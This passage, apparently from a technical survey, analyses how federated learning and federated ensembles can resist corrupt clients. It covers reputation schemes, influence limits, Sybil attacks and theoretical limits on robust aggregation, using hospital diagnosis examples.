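With β = 0.9, the average covers roughly the last ten gradients. This cancels most of the random variation but leaves any consistent bias, which the server's robust rule can then detect more easily. With suitable settings, the guaranteed bound on the error then shrinks towards zero as training continues. Momentum generally improved all five robust rules that Karimireddy and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, 5 of them corrupt (11 in one attack).

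Centered clipping, which the same paper introduced, uses the previous round's result as its default reference point. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) shows that attackers who know this reference point can redesign existing attacks to get around the defence.

The case for memory is somewhat weaker in a federated ensemble because small changes to predictions cannot accumulate from one patient to the next. Lowering one client's probability by 0.05 changes only answers that were already very close. Karimireddy and colleagues also assume that all clients draw their data from the same population. Under label skew, an honest hospital where melanoma is rare could have the same record as the dishonest client.

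### Counting good and bad rounds

The simplest record is a *beta reputation*. It uses the Bayesian formula mentioned earlier with FLPhish, but counts a client's good rounds g and bad rounds b instead of its test results:

reputation = (g + 1) / (g + b + 2)

A new client starts at 0.5. If the server initially considers every rate of good behaviour from 0 to 1 equally likely, this formula gives the expected rate after it has seen g good rounds and b bad ones. (The name comes from the beta distribution, which describes the server's remaining uncertainty.)

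Using these reputations as weights is fairly safe, because no reputation can exceed 1. Suppose 13 honest clients have each been right on 40 of 50 queries, and four colluders have been right on all 50. The honest clients each have a reputation of 41/52, or 0.79, and the colluders each have 51/52, or 0.98. The colluders can overturn margins below 0.38, compared with 0.31 under equal weights.

But counting correct answers doesn't discourage inflated confidence, because a correct prediction counts the same at 0.55 as at 0.99. The server can fix this by splitting each round between the two counts, adding 1 − ℓ to g and ℓ to b, where ℓ is the client's Brier loss on a two-class query. The sum g + b still equals the number of queries, so the reputation falls linearly with the client's total loss. Since the Brier score is proper, a client maximizes its expected reputation by reporting its true beliefs.

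### Combining several measures of behaviour

In *FLARE*, a method for federated training, Younesi, Kiss and colleagues (2025) give each client three scores. The first measures consistency. It compares the direction of the client's latest update with the average of its past updates:

new r₁ = 0.7 × old r₁ + 0.3 × (similarity of direction)

The similarity is 1 if the directions are the same and −1 if they are opposite. The second score, r₂, is 1 if the update is within a distance d = 2.5 of the average of all the clients' updates, measured relative to the usual variation, and exp(−0.5(d − 2.5)) if it is farther away. The third combines attendance with regular response times:

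r₃ = 0.7 × (participation rate) + 0.3 / (1 + variance of response times)

The reputation R is a weighted average of these scores. The server changes the weights during training, for example by emphasising r₂ if it has recently seen many exaggerated gradients. It compares R with a threshold Θ, which starts at 0.5, rises as training settles down, and falls when many clients look suspicious. A client with R above Θ has a weight of 1, one between Θ/2 and Θ has a weight of R/Θ, and the server excludes anyone below Θ/2. (The published algorithm instead weights the remaining clients by R times their dataset size, which would again reward clients that exaggerate how much data they have.)

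After each round, a client's reputation R rises by 0.05 for good behaviour or falls by 0.15 for suspicious behaviour. However, the algorithm recalculates R from the three scores the next time the client takes part, so it is unclear how much these changes affect the weights.

Younesi and colleagues tested FLARE for 200 rounds with 100 clients, and the server selected ten of them each round. When the attackers sent random noise, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.2% with 5% of clients corrupt and 85.1% with 30% corrupt. Replacing the gradual weights with a simple choice between accepting and rejecting clients lowered accuracy in the 30% case to 76.7%. Removing the attendance score instead lowered it by 2.7 points, and on average this score had the smallest effect of the three.

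The results were much worse for "A Little Is Enough", the attack that keeps corrupt gradients close to honest ones. FLARE's F1 score was 0.86 on handwritten digits but only 0.29 on CIFAR-10 and 0.23 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The paper describes these as scores for detecting malicious clients. But it also gives a score of 0.96 for a run on the digits with no attackers to detect, so the scores may instead measure how well the trained model classified images. Either way, the defence seems to have failed on two of the three datasets. The average loss on CIFAR-10 rose from 1.49 without an attack to 3.85 with this one. If this is the usual logarithmic loss, a model that gave all ten classes the same probability would have a lower loss, 2.30.

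An ensemble could use a version of r₂ that compares prediction vectors, but r₁ has no obvious equivalent, because an honest client's predictions for different patients have no common direction.

### Judging clients by their agreement with others

A server without correct answers can base each client's reputation on how far that client is from the rest. *RobustFed* (Tahmasebian, Lou and Xiong, 2021) takes this approach from crowdsourcing, where organisers combine workers' answers without knowing who is reliable. In the paper's example, three workers answer 1.72, 1.70 and 1.90 to the same question, and the average is 1.77. The third worker also differs from the first two on several other questions, so a method that estimates the answers and the workers' reliability together gives 1.72, the correct answer. *RobustFed* applies the same idea to model updates over several rounds.

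Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta (2024), in *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning*, study federated distillation, which is much closer to a federated ensemble. In their version, the server trains its own model on the clients' combined predictions for public images. Even without a defence, this system withstood naive attacks much better than one that shares parameters. On CINIC-10, parameter sharing collapsed when 10% of the clients sent random noise. With prediction sharing, accuracy fell by only about three percentage points when 45% of the clients gave each image the same randomly chosen label.

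Roux and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that predictions are much more restricted than model parameters. A parameter can be any number, so one client that knows the others' parameters can choose its own to produce any average it wants. Two probability vectors can be at most √2 apart, so if a fraction α of the clients are corrupt, they can move the average by at most √2 × α from the honest clients' average. The second reason is that predictions affect the server's model only indirectly, through training. A federated ensemble lacks this second protection because it gives the combined prediction straight to the user.

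Two better attacks, close relatives of ones that Dhasade and colleagues used, did far more damage. The corrupt clients put all their probability either on the least likely class or on the class least similar to the honest clients' top choice. To defend against them, Roux and colleagues propose *ExpGuard*, which gives each client an outlier score σ in every round and updates its weight p according to

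new p = old p × exp(−σ)

The best version finds the direction in which the clients' predictions vary most and scores each client by its distance along that direction. This helps because colluders who want to move the average have to push it in roughly the same direction, which increases the variation along it.

The table gives accuracy (%) on CINIC-10 when 9 of 20 clients were corrupt. With only honest clients, accuracy was 80.2%. The *geometric median* is the vector with the smallest total distance from the clients' vectors. Cronus is an earlier method that discards half of the predictions as outliers.

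| Rule | Random label | Least likely class | Least similar class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 76.9 | 54.6 | 45.9 |
| Geometric median | 79.3 | 75.0 | 71.2 |
| Cronus | 76.6 | 71.1 | 65.9 |
| ExpGuard | 78.8 | 77.4 | 79.2 |

ExpGuard did well, but this seems to be due more to its better way of measuring outliers than to adding up the scores over time. When Roux and colleagues based the outlier scores on distance from the geometric median instead, accuracy under the last two attacks was 73.8% and 71.9%, about the same as with the geometric median alone.

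The attackers can also disguise themselves by keeping their predictions within the range of the honest clients' predictions for each image. This reduced ExpGuard's accuracy to about 73% on CINIC-10, and from 57–62% to 46–49% on CIFAR-100. Roux and colleagues report that the plain average did slightly better than ExpGuard against disguised attacks, but they still prefer ExpGuard because its worst result is much better.

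These experiments gave the server far more evidence than a group of hospitals would have. The public dataset for CINIC-10 contained 90,000 images, and every client classified all of them in each of ten rounds. The honest clients' data also came from a single population. With label skew, an honest hospital might have an outlier score 0.2 higher than everyone else's in every round, and after ten rounds its weight would be only 14% of theirs.

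### Behaving well, then turning

A client can exploit any of these reputations by behaving well at first. After 50 good rounds, its beta reputation is 51/52. It can then misbehave in 50 rounds before its reputation falls back to its starting value of 0.5.

The server can shorten this period with a *forgetting factor*. Before each new round, it multiplies g and b by, for example, 0.9, so old rounds gradually stop counting. After 50 good rounds, g is about 9.9 instead of 50, and seven bad rounds are enough to bring the reputation below 0.5. But bad rounds fade just as quickly, so a client with 50 of them needs only seven good rounds to get back above 0.5.

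Forgetting also helps a client that alternates between good and bad behaviour. If it misbehaves in every tenth round, its reputation eventually moves between 0.79 and 0.87, while a client with a perfect record has 0.92. The attacker therefore keeps at least 86% of the weight it would have if it always behaved well.

To prevent this, FLARE makes reputation easier to lose than to gain. A client loses 0.15 for a bad round and gains 0.05 for a good one, so under this rule alone, it gains reputation overall if it attacks in fewer than a quarter of the rounds. The alternating attackers in the experiments attacked in 30% of rounds, which would lose them a net 0.10 over ten rounds. If they had attacked in 20% of rounds, they would have gained 0.10. With a fifth of the clients corrupt, FLARE's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.0% under the alternating attack, close to its 88.6% when attackers sent random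 noise.

A patient attacker could gain much more from ExpGuard, because it doesn't limit the ratio between clients' weights. Suppose a client always predicts what it expects the others to predict, and its outlier score is 0.1 lower than everyone else's in each round. After the ten rounds in the experiments, it would have only 2.7 times as much weight as any other client. After 50 rounds, it would have 148 times as much. Among 17 clients, that is 90% of the total weight, enough to decide every query by itself. If the client then attacked and its score rose to 1 above the others', its advantage would last five rounds.

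A track record cannot lower a client's weight before the client's first bad prediction. A server that uses reputations therefore also needs the cap on weight shares described earlier, or some check on the current round, such as Bant's rule of ignoring any gradient that increases the trial loss.

### Influence as a budget

In 2007, Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami proposed a different kind of limit for recommender systems, which predict what a user will like from other people's ratings. Companies can try to promote their products on these systems by creating fake accounts. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) describes how their *influence limiter* gives each rater a budget of influence. Raters earn more by improving the predictions and lose some by making them worse.

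The system processes ratings one at a time and records how each one changes the prediction for a particular user. When the user later rates the item, the system can calculate whether each change increased or reduced the error. It limits a rater's influence on the next item so that the harm the rater could do there is at most the good it has done so far plus a small allowance of c/n. A rater's total harm minus its total benefit therefore never exceeds c/n, so an attacker with n identities can do at most c in net damage over all items, however the ratings arrive and however few honest raters there are. Rating honestly is also the best strategy for a rater that wants as much influence as possible.

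A federated ensemble could use a simple version of this with the Brier loss. For each client in turn, the server compares its current combined prediction with the one it would make if it fully included that client. It then moves a fraction β of the way from the first to the second, where β is the smaller of the client's budget and 1. On a two-class query, this can raise the Brier loss by at most β, so the client can never raise the loss by more than its budget. Once the server knows the correct answer, it adds to the client's budget β times the reduction in loss that full inclusion would have brought, or subtracts β times the increase.

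Suppose the server limits the total damage from 100 identities to 1, the Brier loss from one completely wrong prediction. Each client starts with a budget of 0.01. If fully including an honest client would reduce the loss by 0.2 on every query, its budget grows by a factor of 1.2 per query and reaches 1 after 26 queries. During this period, the server misses up to 4.1 of the 5.2 total reduction in loss that the client could have provided.

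For the same protection against 10,000 identities, clients have to start with a budget of 0.0001. An honest client then needs 51 queries to reach full influence. Multiplying the number of identities by 100 roughly doubles the wait, because the budget grows exponentially. This agrees with Resnick and Sami's general result that the influence limiter discards information of order at most log(n/c) from each honest rater.

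The limit applies to net damage, so it doesn't protect every patient. A client that has improved 26 diagnoses may have a large enough budget to replace the next answer with its own. If it deliberately caused a wrong diagnosis, its overall contribution could still be positive. Resnick and Sami chose a net limit on purpose, since a strict limit on each item would prevent reliable raters from gaining influence. In medicine, the server would probably need both kinds of limit.

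If labels arrive slowly, for example because biopsies take several weeks, a client could use the same budget on many patients before the server detects the first error. To prevent this, the server would have to set aside part of the budget for each unresolved query, which would also leave honest clients with less influence. The budget also covers only the immediate change in a prediction. Resnick and Sami warn that their bound does not include the further harm a rater may do if its rating affects later predictions.

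### New names and honest newcomers

In a *Sybil attack*, one participant pretends to be many. The attack is effective against any reputation system that gives new clients substantial weight. Suppose 13 honest clients have beta reputations close to 1, and an attacker registers new clients that each start at 0.5. With 26 new clients, the attacker has as much weight as all the honest clients together. A client that the server has caught also benefits from registering again under a new name, since this would raise a reputation of 0.2 to 0.5.

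To prevent this, the server can start newcomers at a much lower reputation. With the formula (g + 1)/(g + b + 100), a new client starts at 0.01 and the attacker needs about 1,300 identities to match the honest clients. But an honest hospital then needs 98 good rounds to reach 0.5, even if it joins with the best model in the group. Until then, patients at every hospital would get little benefit from that model.

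Some delay in trusting clients is unavoidable when an attacker can register many identities. Suppose an attacker registers 1,024 clients that guess independently on queries with two equally common classes. After ten queries, on average one will have a perfect record by luck. The server can't distinguish it from an excellent honest client, so it has to wait longer before trusting anyone. Each doubling of the number of identities adds about one query to the wait.

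Resnick and Sami proved more generally that any system that limits the damage from n identities to c must, in the worst case, discard information of order at least log(n/c) from every honest rater. The influence limiter is therefore within a constant factor of the best possible. This also means that no useful system can withstand an attacker with unlimited identities, because it would have to ignore honest raters completely.

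The best solution is to make new identities hard to get. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance, perhaps with proof of identity. This should be practical for hospitals, since there are few of them and they already have legal identities, but it is much harder for an open system of mobile phones. FLARE and ExpGuard assume that clients cannot change or forge identities, so their results do not apply if a client can register again.

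### Clients that change sides

A registered client's behaviour can still change. An intruder may take over a hospital's computer for a week, or a faulty software update may break its model until the next update repairs it. An old record can then lead the server to give too much weight to a client that has just become corrupt and too little to one that has recovered.

If the set of corrupt clients can change in every round, memory cannot provide the protection it gives against a fixed set. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that their lower bound then applies to every training method, so none is guaranteed to converge. Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024), in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, study sets that change only occasionally. Their method, DynaBRO, tolerates about √T changes in T rounds with almost no loss in its guaranteed rate of convergence. In 10,000 rounds, that is about 100 changes,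 ignoring constants. With more changes, the guarantee weakens in proportion to their number.

DynaBRO works by using only a short history. Dorfman and colleagues calculate that in a training run of 10,000 rounds, again ignoring constants, one early method uses all 10,000 rounds, another uses windows of about 316, and momentum with the usual theoretical settings uses about 100. DynaBRO uses about ten rounds on average.

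Short histories normally leave more random variation for attackers to hide in. DynaBRO gets around this by occasionally using a much longer one. In each round, the server draws a random number J, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. The clients calculate gradients from 1, 2^(J−1) and 2^J examples, and the server combines each group with a robust rule to get g⁰, g^(J−1) and g^J. Its estimate is

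g⁰ + 2^J (g^J − g^(J−1))

Large values of J are rare, but the factor 2^J compensates for this exactly. Averaged over all possible draws, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving only the gradient from the largest permitted number of examples. On average, the estimate is therefore as accurate as if the server used that many examples every time, although it usually needs only a few. If clients switch between honest and dishonest behavior during one of the rare long calculations, the factor 2^J could greatly magnify the resulting error, so DynaBRO adds a filter to catch such cases.

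The guarantee requires fewer than half of the clients to be corrupt in every round and assumes that the honest ones draw from the same population. The random estimate also has no direct use in an ensemble, because there is no gradient to calculate.

A server that keeps reputations must choose how many past queries to count. In the first example, the dishonest client's steady shift of 0.05 was five standard deviations from zero after 100 queries. Over only the last ten queries, the same shift is just 1.6 standard deviations from zero, and a group of 17 honest clients would often include one that looks equally suspicious. A longer record would expose the shift, but a client that became dishonest after 90 honest queries would still have a mostly honest record ten queries later.

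## What can no weighting rule guarantee?

Some failures remain whatever weighting rule the server chooses, because two situations with different right answers can produce exactly the same messages. Every rule is then wrong in at least one of them. Keeping longer records, auditing clients and replacing an average with a median each help against some other attacks.

### When half the weight is corrupt

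Suppose eight hospitals report with certainty that a skin lesion is a melanoma, and eight others report with certainty that it is a harmless mole. In one world, the melanoma group is honest and the mole group is lying, and in another, the roles are reversed. The server receives the same 16 vectors in both worlds, so it gives the same answer in both and is wrong in one. If it tosses a coin instead, it is wrong half the time in each.

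*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) describes the same symmetry for estimating an average. If half the data are fake, they can have the same distribution as the real data, shifted by a large amount, and nothing in the data shows which half is real. The argument depends only on what clients send, so it applies to predictions as well as to model updates. Track records don't help distinguish the two groups if both have behaved identically until now.

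When the honest clients all agree, a weighting rule can guarantee their answer if and only if fewer than half of all clients are dishonest. For example, nine honest hospitals can outvote eight liars. When the honest clients disagree, far fewer liars can defeat any rule. Suppose up to four of 17 clients may be corrupt. Four clients are certain of "melanoma", four are certain of "mole", and the other nine give each class 0.5. If the melanoma group is corrupt, the 13 honest clients favour "mole" by an average margin of 4/13, or 0.31. If the mole group is corrupt, they favour "melanoma" by the same margin. The predictions are identical in both cases, so no rule can choose the class the honest clients favour in both.

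With f corrupt clients out of n, the same construction works for any honest margin up to f/(n − f). Above that margin, the equal-weight average is already safe, so if the server can assume only the margin, no median, trimmed mean or trained network can improve on the average. Those rules can help only when the honest clients also agree closely with each other, so in Theorem 1 Dhasade and colleagues compare the margin with the spread of the honest predictions.

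If a rule treats a client with weight 3 like three clients with weight 1, the limit applies to the corrupt clients' share of the weight instead of their number. In the *ChainLearn* example with two honest newcomers, a single hospital reporting false figures could hold 50.2% of the weight. A majority vote among the same three hospitals would have withstood one liar if the other two agreed. Under ExpGuard, one client among 17 could build up 90% of the weight over time. Any scheme that lets clients earn or claim weight can therefore lose its guarantee with very few corrupt clients, unless it caps their shares.

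Weights can also move the limit in the other direction. If ten of 17 clients are corrupt but have only 1% of the weight each, the seven honest ones still control 90%, though this protection depends entirely on the evidence used to set the weights.

### The lone expert

Sixteen hospitals examine a patient's rash, and each gives eczema a probability of 0.8 and psoriasis 0.2. A seventeenth gives 0.95 to a rare skin lymphoma and 0.05 to eczema. It may be the only hospital that has ever treated this lymphoma, or it may be lying, and its message is the same in either case.

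Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) argue in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* that, during training, the server cannot tell whether an update that looks very different from the rest is an attack or a valuable source of specialised data.

The seventeenth hospital would need about 47% of the total weight for the lymphoma diagnosis to win a weighted average. A dishonest client with that much weight could overturn any margin below 0.89. Any rule that lets the expert correct this patient's diagnosis would therefore also let a dishonest client in the same position cause a misdiagnosis for almost any patient.

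A rule that meets the usual definition of robust averaging must ignore the expert. The other 16 hospitals send identical vectors, so a rule that tolerates one corrupt client has to return exactly that vector, whatever the seventeenth sends.

The server's records of past disagreements stop predicting who is right once attackers learn how the server uses them. Suppose nine out of ten lone dissenters in the records were right, and the server therefore follows the next one. Attackers who learn this have a reason to dissent alone, so the share of lone dissenters who are right can fall.

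Losing experts can reduce accuracy even when nobody is dishonest. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a model on handwritten digits with 20 honest clients. Some digits were much rarer than others, and different clients held different digits. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, compared with 80.4% for the coordinate-wise median and 82.6% for the geometric median. Both medians were above 97% when the digits were spread evenly over the clients. Karimireddy and colleagues attribute the loss to the rarer digits, which the medians largely ignored.

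An attacker can exploit this without sending anything that looks false. In a "mimic" attack, the corrupt clients all copy one honest client, so its data count several times and other clients' data count less. With five of 25 clients corrupt and different clients holding different digits, accuracy was 92.7% under plain averaging, 78.9% under the geometric median and 64.3% under the coordinate-wise median. A server might notice exact copies, but a little added noise would disguise them. Two honest hospitals with the same model could also send nearly identical predictions.

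Karimireddy and colleagues recover part of the loss with *bucketing*, which averages randomly chosen groups of clients before applying the robust rule. With groups of two, accuracy under the mimic attack rose to 91.2% for the geometric median and 78.6% for the coordinate-wise median. But one corrupt client can spoil its whole group's average. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* that groups of two can reduce the tolerable fraction of corrupt clients from a half to a quarter. Bucketing wouldn't help the patient with lymphoma either. The pair that includes the expert would give lymphoma about 0.48 and every other pair would give it zero, so the median would still be zero.

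### Errors that more data cannot remove

Even ordinary differences between honest clients can make dishonest estimates impossible to identify. Suppose 17 clients estimate the probability of melanoma, up to four may be corrupt, and the server knows only that the honest estimates lie within a range of width w. Four clients send the top of the range and 13 send the bottom. If those four are corrupt, the honest average is at the bottom. If they are honest and four of the other 13 are corrupt, the honest average is 4/13 of the way up the range. These two averages are 4w/13 apart, so any figure the server chooses misses one of them by at least 2w/13.

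If the honest estimates differ by at most 0.1, this unavoidable error is 0.015. In the earlier label-skew example, two honest hospitals estimated 0.9 and 0.1 for the same image, so w was 0.8 and the unavoidable error would be 0.12. Asking the clients again doesn't reduce it, because they can repeat their answers.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove a similar result for training. Let δ be the fraction of corrupt clients, μ a measure of how sharply the loss curves, and ζ² the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average. For any training method, there is a problem on which the expected error stays at least of order

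δζ²/μ

however long the training lasts. Their proof compares a world in which every client is honest with one in which a fraction δ is corrupt but behaves as before. The best model parameter is √δ × ζ/μ in one world and 0 in the other. The server sees the same loss functions in both, so its answer is at least half that distance from one of the two best values, and the extra loss grows with the square of the distance.

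This bound looks like the one for rules without memory in the previous section, but there the variation came from random noise in each client's gradients, which momentum averages out. The differences that ζ measures come from the clients' data and don't average out over time. Doubling them quadruples the lowest error any method can guarantee.

Label skew usually makes honest gradients differ more, which raises this floor and makes malicious updates harder to detect. *Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity* reports that older attacks such as "A Little Is Enough" became significantly more effective once they were recalibrated to the larger variation between honest clients. They often did more harm than attacks designed for uneven data.

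For averages of any vectors, including predictions, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, give a limit in terms of κ, the constant that bounds a robust rule's squared error relative to the variance of the honest vectors. No rule that tolerates f corrupt clients can have

κ < f/(n − 2f)

Suppose n − f clients send 0 and f clients send 1. The honest group may be the clients that sent 0, in which case its variance is 0 and the rule has to return 0. But the honest group may instead be the f clients that sent 1 and n − 2f of those that sent 0. Its average is then f/(n − f) and its variance is f(n − 2f)/(n − f)². The squared error of returning 0, divided by this variance, is f/(n − 2f).

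With four corrupt clients out of 17, the limit is 0.44, whereas the trimmed mean's proven κ is 3.85. Both figures shrink towards zero as the corrupt fraction falls, but the proven κ of the coordinate-wise and geometric medians stays above 4 however small that fraction is. Allouah and colleagues remedy this with *nearest neighbour mixing*, which replaces each vector with the average of its n − f nearest neighbours, including itself, before the server applies a robust rule. In their experiments, this did significantly better than earlier methods. But according to a condition that Wang and colleagues cite, mixing can improve the proven κ only if fewer than one in nine clients are corrupt. With four corrupt clients out of 17, it would raise the coordinate-wise median's proven κ from about 8 to 23.

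Wang and colleagues show that centered clipping leaves a bias even if it starts from the true honest average, because distant outliers still pull on the result with limited force. If the outliers all pull in the same direction and are not too numerous, the paper's formula gives a squared error of exactly f/(n − 2f) times the honest variance, which equals the lower limit on any rule's worst-case error. Their own rule removes the bias in their example by ignoring distant vectors completely, but attackers can respond by moving closer, and the same limit still applies.

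### When many honest clients have little at stake

Training has a further limit that depends on how the differences between clients grow. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, assume that the average squared distance between the honest clients' gradients and their mean is at most

G² + B² × (squared length of the mean gradient)

G measures the differences that remain at the best model, where the mean gradient is zero. B measures how much the differences can grow as the model moves away from it. They prove that no method can guarantee a bounded error unless the corrupt fraction is below 1/(2 + B²). Below that point, the guaranteed error can't be lower than

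G²/(8μ) × f/(n − (2 + B²)f)

The table applies these formulas to 17 clients. The last column gives the factor f/(n − (2 + B²)f) for four corrupt clients.

| B² | Corrupt fraction must be below | Most corrupt clients allowed | Factor with 4 corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 8 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 5 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 1/5 | 3 | no guarantee |

The proof resembles the earlier example with nine undecided clients. One group of f clients has its best model at one point, and another group of f has its best model at a second point. The remaining n − 2f clients are honest and have lower loss at the second point, but their losses are so flat that the server's choice of model barely affects them. They therefore provide little evidence about which group of f is corrupt, and the server can't tell. A larger B allows the remaining clients' losses to be flatter and the two best models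 to be farther apart.

In a federated ensemble, honest clients that know nothing about a case leave the same gap. But the formula 1/(2 + B²) doesn't apply, because it depends on model parameters being able to differ without limit. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the error in a combined prediction is bounded.

Karimireddy and colleagues also describe how training can avoid the floor. If a model is large enough to fit every honest client's data at once, each honest gradient is zero at the best model, and the permanent differences disappear. Their method can then reach the best model despite attackers if B² is less than 1/(60cδ), where c is a constant of the aggregation rule. With c = 1 and a tenth of the clients corrupt, B² has to be below 0.17, so the honest gradients have to be fairly similar throughout training. They note that a larger ζ² can compensate for a smaller B², but the larger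 ζ² brings the floor back.

An ensemble can't avoid this problem in a comparable way. Larger networks wouldn't make the two hospitals' predictions agree in the label-skew example, because each prediction is right for that hospital's own patients.

### The price of protection

A rule that can withstand corrupt clients also makes errors when there are none. Yang, Shi and Li (2025), in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, prove that the worst-case error without attackers increases with the number of corrupt clients that a rule can tolerate. Let f̂ be the number the server prepares for. Even if all n clients are honest, κ is at least

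f̂/(n − f̂)

The example with zeros and ones explains this too. If all clients are honest, and f̂ of them send 1 while the rest send 0, the true average is f̂/n. The rule still has to return 0, because the server can't verify that everyone is honest. For 17 clients, the lower limit on κ is 0.06 if the server is set to tolerate one corrupt client, 0.31 for four and 0.89 for eight. When no client is corrupt, the trimmed mean reaches these limits exactly.

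Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, extend the result to servers that misjudge f, the actual number of corrupt clients. If f̂ is at least f, κ cannot be lower than

f̂/(n − f − f̂)

In training, the remaining error grows in proportion to this fraction times G². If four of 17 clients are corrupt, preparing for four gives a lower limit of 0.44, and preparing for eight gives 1.6. Chen and colleagues also construct a rule whose κ is at most 84 times the lower limit, so the formula is a much better guide to how the error grows than to its size for a particular group.

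If a rule assumes fewer attackers (f̂) than there are (f), it may have no guarantee. A trimmed mean that drops the three highest and three lowest values can leave a fourth attacker's value in the average, and in training that value can be arbitrarily large.

Chen and colleagues tested the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients. The attackers sent random noise. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the strongest and weakest of three levels of label skew.

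| Number prepared for (f̂) | No attackers, strong skew | No attackers, weak skew | 4 attackers, strong skew | 4 attackers, weak skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 5 | 47.3 | 77.7 | 49.8 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

When there were no attackers, preparing for seven lowered performance by 22 percentage points under strong skew but only about two under weak skew. Protection therefore reduces performance most when clients differ most, which is also when a good weighting rule can help most.

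With strong skew and f̂ = 4, accuracy was higher with four attackers than with none, probably because random noise is easy to trim. When attackers send the most extreme values, the trimmed mean drops mostly those, whereas without attackers it drops only honest values. A subtler attack would probably have done more damage.

Underestimating f by one was disastrous in this experiment, while overestimating it by one lost at most five points, which seems a good reason to err on the high side in training. Wang and colleagues report that their rule remains robust if the server always assumes that about half the clients are corrupt. That avoids underestimation, but any rule with a guarantee for so many corrupt clients loses a lot in the worst case when few are corrupt.

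Underestimating f does less harm in a federated ensemble because one leftover probability can't exceed 1. Suppose 13 honest clients send (0.6, 0.4) and four corrupt ones send (0, 1). A trimmed mean that drops four values at each end returns (0.6, 0.4). If it drops only three, it returns about (0.55, 0.45). The predicted class stays the same, but the margin falls from 0.20 to 0.09, so a closer case could have changed class. The harm from overestimating f still applies in full, since the lower limit on κ holds for any vectors.

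### Which assumptions lift which limits

If two halves of the clients disagree, the server can use trusted labelled data to decide between them. Charikar and colleagues study a "semi-verified" setting, in which the server has a lot of untrusted data and a few verified examples. If it can narrow the possibilities to m candidates, it needs only about log(m) verified examples to choose among them.

The logarithm appears for the same reason as in the earlier example of 1,024 guessing clients, where each doubling of their number added about one query to the wait. Real models are harder to tell apart because even the best one makes mistakes, but the same principle lets Bant work with a single honest participant.

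Labelled cases help the lone expert only if some of them are of the disease it specializes in. If one case in 1,000 is a skin lymphoma, a random set of 1,000 labelled cases has a 37% chance of containing none. The server would have to seek out such cases, and the expert would still have to behave as honestly on patients as it did on the test.

Verified identities prevent an attacker from adding clients until it has a majority, so an assumption such as "at most four of 17 are corrupt" has some meaning. They don't show which clients are corrupt, but they can still help the lone expert if the server uses them to find evidence that the hospital didn't supply. For example, a national registry may confirm that this hospital treats most of the country's skin lymphomas. The server could then give it more weight for that disease alone, although an intruder who took over the hospital's computer would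 also gain the extra weight.

Assuming that honest clients differ only slightly lowers the error floor, which is proportional to w in the prediction example and to ζ² in training. The assumption doesn't protect against a corrupt majority, because even honest clients that agree perfectly can be outnumbered. It also rules out the lone expert by definition. The server cannot confirm the assumption from the messages, since an honest client that violates it looks like an attacker.

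If none of these assumptions is safe, the server can offer a weaker guarantee. In *list-decodable learning*, it returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be close to correct. Charikar and colleagues trace this approach to work from 2008. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) lists ten later papers that design such methods for basic statistical problems.

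The idea works because false data that resemble the honest data can shift the result only a little, while false data that are very different form a separate cluster, which the server can report as another candidate. When a fraction α of the data is honest, and α is at most a half, Charikar and colleagues can estimate an average with an error of roughly σ/√α, ignoring constants and logarithms, where σ² bounds the variance of the honest data. If a quarter of the data is honest, the error is about 2σ.

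For diagnoses, the simplest version counts first choices. Suppose at least five of 17 hospitals are honest and know the right answer. The server lists every diagnosis that at least five hospitals put first. This list has at most three diagnoses and includes the correct one, even if the other 12 hospitals collude.

To include a lone expert's diagnosis, the server would have to list every hospital's first choice. In the rash example, a doctor would see that 16 hospitals favour eczema and one favours lymphoma, and could order a biopsy. But the longer list would also let any liar add a frightening diagnosis, and some patients would then have unnecessary biopsies.
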